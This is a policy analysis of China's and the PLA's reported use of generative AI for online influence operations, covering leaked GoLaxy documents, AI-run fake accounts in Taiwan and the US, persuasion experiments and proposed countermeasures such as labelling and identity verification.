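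The documents are strong evidence of what GoLaxy collected. They include profiles of at least 117 US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American public figures, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). Doublethink Lab found that the Taiwan database holds 170 files on politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one per resident, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

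It is harder to tell how much of this GoLaxy has used. Axios could not independently verify the documents for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), though Vanderbilt University has since released them. GoLaxy denies the claims and says it has no affiliation with any government agency, but The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) points out that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded the company.

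GoLaxy, a company that sells AI-run influence campaigns, says Strategic Support Force units have used its system. This is the closest public link between the PLA and a company of this kind. The statement is plausible, but it is a sales claim, and it does not show that the units used generative AI or targeted foreigners.

Some of the most advanced activity is also the least clearly attributed. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), The New York Times reported in September 2026 that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to run fake accounts. Hundreds of agents opened the accounts, wrote the posts and coordinated the messaging, with little human involvement. US officials and researchers quoted in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) considered the Chinese campaign state-backed but did not name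 an agency. They called the campaigns crude, but this activity is the nearest known equivalent to Li's design, and it goes further because the agents also acquired the accounts.

Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026 produced two more cases. In *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, Barnes (2026) reported on AI personas that start with food, animals and celebrities before turning to politics. Vanderbilt University did the underlying research, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). The suspected operator is a group aligned with the Chinese government. The personas behave much like the dog-loving friend in Marcellino and colleagues' opening scenario.

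BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese outlet, found more than 500 fake videos aimed at Taiwan's ruling party (洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*). Some of the accounts that spread the videos had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused of influence operations. The other clues were circumstantial. Supposedly Taiwanese accounts used the mainland's simplified characters and posted mainly during office hours.

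Taiwan's government blames China as a whole for the trend. Its National Security Bureau reports a sharp rise in Chinese disinformation and bot activity in 2025, according to Takagi's *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026). EFE's *Taiwán denuncia que China está usando IA para "influir" en elecciones locales* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Taiwan accused China of expanding its use of AI to sway the local elections. An increase in volume does not show which agency is responsible or how much of the material AI produced.

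Much Chinese activity still seems to need no AI. According to Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, a network from China that targeted Taiwan, which Meta removed from Facebook, appears to have relied on manual coordination. Shortly before the US midterms, the research firm Graphika found accounts posing as American voters on X and connected them to Spamouflage, a long-running network that Meta has attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. None of the findings that Tang (2026) reports in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* involves AI. Darren Linvill, who tracks the network at Clemson University, called it "famously bad at mimicking real Americans".

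### What the PLA has tried to buy

The best new evidence about the PLA itself comes from its shopping lists. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in which it invited companies to bid for work. A few of them concern influence directly:

- One asks for an "intelligent deepfake system". It would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library", swap faces and heads in videos, and generate synthetic scenes with sound.
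- Another asks for a system that uses a large language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets in depth.
- A third asks for a platform that would simulate how information spreads through online social networks, how public opinion changes and how influence campaigns unfold.

The third resembles the "supernetwork" of CCP-sponsored researchers, but a request for bids is stronger evidence than a journal article because it shows that someone in the PLA wanted a product and was prepared to pay for it.

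A request does not show that anyone delivered the product. Most of the requests in the study had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation. Not all of the tools were for use abroad. One request was for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another was for software to detect deepfakes. The study found that the PLA had requested deepfake tools, so a headline saying researchers had detected the PLA using them would be wrong.

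Takagi is more sceptical about the PLA's larger ambitions. He thinks its ideas for intimidating elites and manipulating senior decision-makers "remain largely theoretical". He analysed essays on military theory in the PLA Daily from 2023 and 2024 and found that they focused on practical uses of AI, such as situational awareness and unmanned weapons. When the essays discussed cognitive operations, they dealt mainly with mass persuasion. This counts against the more extravagant claims about precision attacks, but it is compatible with an interest in bot networks.

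The procurement requests make one of Beauchamp-Mustafaga's three explanations much less likely, because they show that at least some PLA units thought AI-generated fakes and AI-assisted targeting were worth pursuing. The other two are still possible. The PLA may have been slow to turn prototypes into operations, or it may be running operations that nobody has traced to it.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga leans toward the second possibility. He told the commission that he assumed the PLA was relatively good at online influence, partly because it is technically sophisticated and partly because investigators rarely attribute campaigns to it. The first reason is sensible, but relying on the second is risky because attributions would also be rare if the PLA were doing very little.

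## How serious is the threat, and what should be done about it?

A network of fake accounts would be of little use to the PLA if it had no effect on people, even if nobody could detect it. Marcellino and colleagues concede that they do not know how much social media campaigns achieve. They cite research showing some effects, but the size and duration of those effects are unclear. A 2021 RAND study that Beauchamp-Mustafaga co-wrote found that such campaigns do not change strongly held opinions. Pro-Western campaigns attributed to the US government also had little influence.

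China's record looks similar. According to Marcellino and colleagues, foreign researchers concluded that its influence on the result of Taiwan's 2020 election was "minimal at best", although its efforts appear to have worsened polarisation and widened the perceived generational divide. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one account in the Chinese network that Meta described in 2023, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino judged the real-world results "marginal".

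The finding on polarisation is more worrying, because a campaign can divide a society without changing who wins an election. Polarisation is also harder to blame on China, since Taiwan's parties and generations already disagreed about many things.

Beijing continues to fund these campaigns despite their poor results. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that this continued spending suggests it thinks the effort is worthwhile. China's open propaganda may be so badly received that anything covert seems like an improvement. He also suggested that officials may be wasting money on ineffective campaigns because they think Xi Jinping wants them, or because the campaigns let them claim to be working toward his goals. If that is right, the spending is poor evidence that anyone in Beijing thinks the campaigns work. He still warned against complacency, because Chinese operations seemed to be gaining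 more traction online.

### What AI persuasion can do

Two studies from 2026 give much better evidence on AI persuasion than Beauchamp-Mustafaga had. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the basic design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

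The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 points more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Its effect on donations to Save the Children was more than three times that of professional canvassers.

The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. A social bot would have to have similar limits, because an account that answers every comment with an instant essay is obviously not a person. It might still argue as well as a trained debater, and far better than a paid commenter usually can, but only with people willing to argue for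 a quarter of an hour.

The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again after a median of ten months. But the results suggest an advantage for propagandists, because the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage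 point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, they concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

PLA authors discussed using a public model to slowly shift its users' values. This experiment gives little reason to expect that tactic to work, although eight weeks is short and a single economic policy is much narrower than a person's values.

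Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible outside the laboratory. He finds no evidence of such effects. This is a fair challenge, and the tiny audiences for most exposed Chinese posts are consistent with it. But the campaigns that investigators expose may not be the most successful ones.

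### Can a fake crowd change minds?

Neither experiment tested astroturfing. In both, one AI talked to one person, whereas an astroturfing campaign tries to make a view look popular and doesn't need to win an argument. Some people may adopt the view because it seems popular. Others may keep their own opinion but stop voicing it, and a survey that asked only about the issue would miss that change. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, share the RAND researchers' concern about fabricated consensus, but they argue the case without testing it.

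Some evidence suggests that fake crowds can mislead people. Thomas Zerback and Florian Toepfl found that a few comments of the kind Russia's "troll factory" typically posts can bias readers' perceptions of public opinion, according to the University of Passau's *Neuer Artikel veröffentlicht*.

The closest test of whether AI makes a fake crowd more convincing is a 2025 experiment, *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. Some participants saw posts that repeated a false narrative word for word, while others saw versions that AI had reworded. Compared with a control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought the false claim had more support, while the copied posts had no significant effect. However, the difference between reworded and copied posts was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that AI makes a fake crowd more convincing. Participants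 were also no less likely to see the reworded posts as attempts to persuade them.

Rewording posts could still help an operator, because platforms can easily find a thousand identical ones. The main benefit of generative AI would then be that the fake accounts stay up longer, even if readers find them no more convincing.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. When all three agents opposed them on a factual question, participants changed their opinions quickly and substantially. Their opinions changed less, and less consistently, on questions of value, such as policy preferences. When the agents sounded scripted, some participants suspected coordination and became more certain of their original view. Group chats differ from social networks, but if the pattern holds there too,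 fake accounts acting together would be better at spreading a rumour than at changing someone's politics.

There is less evidence from real platforms. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, a 2024 study of Twitter posts about Extinction Rebellion's climate protests, found that contact with bots made the tone of neutral and supportive users more negative but did not affect opponents. The effect was strongest among neutral users, the people a campaign would most want to reach. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused the change in tone.

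*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses posts by covert AI accounts that used invented identities on Reddit for an experiment. Users and moderators objected only after the experiment had ended. However, the accounts posted individual replies and did not try to make an opinion look widely shared. None of these studies has tested what Marcellino and colleagues fear most, a large network of believable fake people whom users get to know over months.

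### Why rules for Western models are not enough

Marcellino and colleagues wanted governments and companies to act before this uncertainty was resolved. They argued that any defence must start by assuming that generative AI is available everywhere and unregulated. Neither safeguards in ChatGPT nor American or European laws on AI developers affect what Russia does with a Russian model, or what the PLA does with PanGu-Alpha, a Chinese one. This assumption has become harder to dispute as Chinese models have improved.

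Western safeguards still have some value, because some Chinese operators continue to use American models and expose themselves by doing so. But operators can go elsewhere if one company turns them away.

Marcellino and colleagues considered restricting the hardware needed to train large models, since chips are easier to control than software. They thought American export limits might help, but would be hard to enforce and would do almost nothing about image generators, which can run on personal computers. Most of their other options therefore concern the places where people encounter fake accounts. They presented all the options for discussion, with trade-offs, and recommended none as an easy choice.

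### Platforms

Beauchamp-Mustafaga proposed requiring platforms to label AI-generated content. At a minimum, users would label their own posts. Ideally, the platforms would develop tools to detect and label AI content automatically, and the rule would cover all such content, not only political advertisements.

Self-labelling won't stop covert operators, who will leave the label off. Automatic labels would be better, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Labels also wouldn't reveal astroturfing, because plenty of real people use AI to write, and a label shows only how a post was written, not whether its supposed author exists.

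Automatic labels also depend on detection, which was poor when he proposed them. Marcellino and colleagues described the available tools as crude, and pointed out that a user could fool OpenAI's detector by asking ChatGPT to vary its words. Beauchamp-Mustafaga still wanted the US government to invest in detection, with dedicated money from Congress, hoping it would eventually overtake generation. The argument for patience is that attackers' advantages have historically been temporary.

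Looking for coordination across accounts may work better than judging posts one at a time, because a network has to coordinate its accounts to be useful, however human each one sounds. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* recommends looking for statistically unlikely consensus, such as supposedly independent people agreeing in ways that real people seldom do.

Marcellino and colleagues also wanted platforms to make fake accounts harder to open and to remove more of them. They reasoned that if AI makes content almost free, the supply of accounts may become the new bottleneck. That focus made sense in 2023, but it is harder to rely on now that AI agents have reportedly opened thousands of accounts themselves.

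The strongest measure they raised is identity verification, similar to the checks banks perform. It would directly reduce the advantage of scale, since one operator could no longer pose as ten thousand people. But anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions, including critics of their own government, and having to give a platform their names may discourage them from speaking. The measure would also apply mainly to American platforms, leaving China and Russia free to manipulate platforms within their influence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga did not include it in his recommendations to the commission.

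A milder option is to require platforms to be more transparent and to give researchers access to their data. This would let outsiders look for coordination and measure a campaign's effects, the two things least understood, though it would not stop the campaign.

### The US government

If fakes are too hard to identify, the government can try to make genuine material easier to recognise. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggested using watermarks, blockchain records or similar technology for important media, especially official statements, to show where and when a picture or document originated and whether anyone had altered it. He thought Congress could be an early adopter. Such authentication would be valuable if someone forged a presidential announcement during a crisis over Taiwan, but it would do little about astroturfing, because people don't expect strangers' comments on social media to be authenticated.

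He also called for better media literacy, starting with government employees. National security staff will need accurate information in a crisis, when fakes are most dangerous and there is least time to check them. He favoured broader education for the public to make the country more resilient in the long run.

Some of the practical advice is now dated. In 2023 Marcellino and colleagues suggested teaching troops to look for visual errors such as extra fingers, but image generators have improved since then. Fake crowds pose a separate problem, because readers can learn to doubt a suspicious video but find it much harder to disregard an impression of what everyone else thinks. According to the University of Passau, Zerback and Toepfl found that warning people in advance did little to prevent the effect of astroturfing comments.

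Beauchamp-Mustafaga considered the US government's disclosures reactive and selective. He proposed a yearly report on foreign attempts to influence American opinion, including their use of generative AI, so that the public could compare one year with the next. He also asked the intelligence agencies to commit in advance to a nonpartisan, declassified assessment of the 2024 election. Their report on the 2022 midterms had taken more than a year to appear. He wanted officials to name Chinese operations more often when they could attribute them, while recognising that exposure can draw attention to a campaign that few people had noticed.

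One of the two bodies he suggested for the yearly report, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to extend its mandate. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the office that had replaced it. The intelligence agencies, his other suggestion, could still produce such a report, but the closures removed a public source of government research on Chinese propaganda just as cases involving AI were becoming more frequent.

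Beauchamp-Mustafaga's most unusual proposal is an independent review of whether America's own information efforts do more good than harm. PLA writers use these operations to justify Chinese ones, so American campaigns that achieve little may do more harm than good if they encourage Beijing to run more of its own. He suggested that the review also examine whether an operation against one adversary provokes another. The poor results of the pro-Western campaigns strengthen the case for a review, though it would be hard to establish how much of China's activity is a response to American operations. Beijing would probably still fear subversion if the United States stopped them.

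Beauchamp-Mustafaga asked for more funding to study Chinese strategy, including cognitive domain operations, and whether Chinese AI models could themselves become tools of influence. The second topic looks more useful to study now that developers outside China have widely adopted those models.

### Taiwan and other partners

Taiwan has more experience of Chinese manipulation than any other democracy, but it has published little of its evidence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wanted the US government to encourage Taiwan to share more, beginning with a declassified report on Chinese efforts around its January 2024 election. This would help fill the gap in evidence that made his own work on the 2018 elections so inconclusive.

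He also wanted the United States to help Taiwan teach other governments what it had learned. Taiwan has formal diplomatic relations with very few countries, so he suggested using the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, an existing programme through which it shares its expertise. Marcellino and colleagues expected the need for such teaching to grow, because generative AI could extend China's social media manipulation to countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, where it had so far been a limited concern.

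### Calling China's bluff

In October 2023 the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a "Global AI Governance Initiative". It stated that China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga responded on 14 November, the day before President Biden was due to meet Xi in San Francisco. In RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), he wrote that "China is lying". His evidence included Microsoft's report on AI-made images and Li Bicheng's research. But he saw the lie as a diplomatic opportunity. Since Beijing had already endorsed the principle in public, Biden could ask Xi to turn it into a bilateral pledge not to use AI to manipulate or otherwise influence each other's populations.

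Beauchamp-Mustafaga accepted that China might well break the agreement, and cited its failure to keep its promises to the Obama administration about stealing American companies' secrets online. But he argued that the pledge did not depend on trust. It would let Washington hold Beijing publicly accountable later, and Biden could make clear to Xi in person that the United States opposed such operations. In his testimony he added that a broken agreement would help the United States work with its allies on the problem.

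This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that the United States can show who broke the pledge. Beijing can deny responsibility for any campaign that can be traced only to a contractor or a provincial police force. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as influence, or Chinese leaders could treat American messages about democracy as the first violation. A narrower ban on AI-run fake accounts would be easier to define and would make that dispute less likely.

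The meeting did not produce the pledge he wanted. Biden and Xi agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that the dialogue appeared to leave out influence operations. Xi reportedly promised Biden that China would not interfere in the 2024 elections, and China's foreign minister repeated the assurance in January, according to The Washington Times (2024). Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress he would believe it when he saw it.
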